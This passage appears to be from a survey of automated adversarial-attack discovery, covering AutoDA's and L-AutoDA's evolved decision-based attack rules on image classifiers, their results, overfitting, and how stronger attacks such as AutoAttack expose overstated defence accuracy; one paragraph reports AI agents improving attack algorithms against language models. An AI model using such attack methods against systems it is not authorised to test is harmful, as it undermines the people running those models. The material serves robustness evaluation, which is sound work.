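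AutoDA generated about 125 billion random programs. Two quick checks removed nearly all of them, 45.5% because they ignored at least one input and 54.5% because they proposed images that were no closer to the original. AutoDA tried only the remaining 0.028%, about 35 million, on a tiny classifier that separates aeroplanes from cars. The best program used ten operations, half as many as Boundary Attack's rule takes when written in the same language.

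The winning program is short enough to write as one formula. Let x be the original image, z the current adversarial image, d the distance between them, u the direction from z to x, n the noise and s the step size. The next candidate is

z + (s²‖n‖² + s⟨u, n⟩)(x − z) − s·d·n

The last term is a random step that gets shorter as the attack closes in, and the middle term pulls the image towards the original. With q = s²‖n‖² and c = s⟨u, n⟩, the candidate's distance from the original works out as

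d · √(1 − q + q² − c²)

Whenever q is between 0 and 1, this is less than d, so every candidate is closer to the original regardless of the noise's direction. The rule that AutoDA's random search found therefore never uses a query on a candidate that is farther away.

The formula also explains why Fu and colleagues' programs failed their distance check on ImageNet. The squared length of the noise is roughly the number of pixel values. With s = 0.01, q is about 0.31 for a CIFAR-10 picture but 26.8 for an image 299 pixels wide, so candidates for the larger image move away from the original. The researchers cut the initial step size to 0.001, which lowers q to about 0.27.

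Below 5,000 queries, AutoDA's best program clearly beat Boundary Attack, a related evolutionary attack and Sign-OPT on all the networks tested. Sign-OPT then caught up and moved slightly ahead on ImageNet and on defended networks. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the program succeeded on 57.4% of images after 20,000 queries, compared with 60.3% for Sign-OPT and 43.1% for Boundary Attack.

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces random programs with ones written by a language model. GPT-3.5 wrote ten proposal rules, then combined and modified the best ones over 20 generations. The search scored each rule by the average distance between its adversarial images and the originals after 8,000 queries, using eight CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the final rule's results on 1,000 images, counting an attack as successful if the ℓ₂ distance was below 0.5.

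| Attack | Success, 2,500 queries | Success, 5,000 | Success, 10,000 | Average distance, 5,000 | Average distance, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-AutoDA | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Boundary Attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% | 1.28 | 0.90 |

The final rule looks more elaborate than it is. It includes two correction terms that the attacker divides by the length of the noise, about 55 on CIFAR-10. One changes the step towards the original by about 2%, and the other is negligible. What remains is

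z + s(x − z) + s·n

which moves the image a little towards the original and adds noise, much like Boundary Attack. The lead over HopSkipJump is also doubtful, because that attack's median distance after 10,000 queries was 0.86 here, about three times what earlier papers had reported.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that by March 2026, AI agents had improved on more than 30 published attack algorithms for language models, mostly by recombining known ideas. The gains held on models the agents hadn't worked with. The paper argues that defenders should treat automated attacks as a minimum test.

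### Does a tuned attack overfit?

An attack tuned on one model may exploit details of that model, or suit only the images and query limit used for tuning. L-AutoDA shows some signs of this. Its selection process used only the distance after 8,000 queries, so it did not reward early success, and the final rule had almost no success within the first 5,000 queries.

The success rates exaggerate the problem, though. After 5,000 queries, L-AutoDA's average distance was much smaller than Boundary Attack's, but its distances varied little between images, and nearly all were still just above the 0.5 threshold. A looser threshold would have made L-AutoDA look better at that point. A more serious limitation is that Guo, Liu and colleagues tuned and tested L-AutoDA on the same type of network, so their results are weak evidence of how it performs on other models.

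The other projects provide better evidence. AutoDA's programs were developed on a tiny two-class network and still worked on much larger networks with up to a thousand classes, after one change to the step size. Yatsura and colleagues' controller was trained on one CIFAR-10 network and improved attacks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It probably transfers well because its only inputs are the number of queries and the recent success rate, which mean the same thing on any dataset.

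Mao and colleagues tested overfitting most directly, by comparing one sequence found using a single CIFAR-10 network with sequences found separately for each of seven defences. The separate searches lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points more on average. But most of those defences were variations on adversarial training, and Mao and colleagues warn that a sequence may not work as well on a different kind of defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* found much larger gains from searching again for each defence.

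Overfitting also matters less when the aim is to test one particular model. An adversarial example within the budget is a real error, however much tuning it took to find, so tuning an attack on a defence without randomness can expose more errors without producing false ones. It can make comparisons between defences unfair, though, because a defence tested with a specially tuned attack will look worse than one tested only with a standard attack.

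### Why stronger attacks matter for judging defences

An attack can miss errors, so the accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. A weak attack misses more errors, which makes that limit too high.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure for 48 of the 49 non-random defences that Croce and Hein tested, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. It also changed their ranking. A defence by Wang and Zhang had a higher published accuracy than one by Carmon and colleagues (66.9% against 62.5%), but AutoAttack reduced the first to 26.9% and the second to 59.5%.

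A fixed set of attacks is convenient for comparing defences, but it can miss errors that a more specific attack would find. A mathematical proof can limit how much further a stronger attack could lower accuracy. For one MNIST network, an earlier proof showed that no change within the budget could cause an error on at least 93.32% of the test images. The gradient attacks left accuracy at 94.88% or higher, while Square Attack reduced it to 93.97% and the full ensemble to 93.96%. Even a perfect attack could therefore lower accuracy by at most another 0.64 percentage points.
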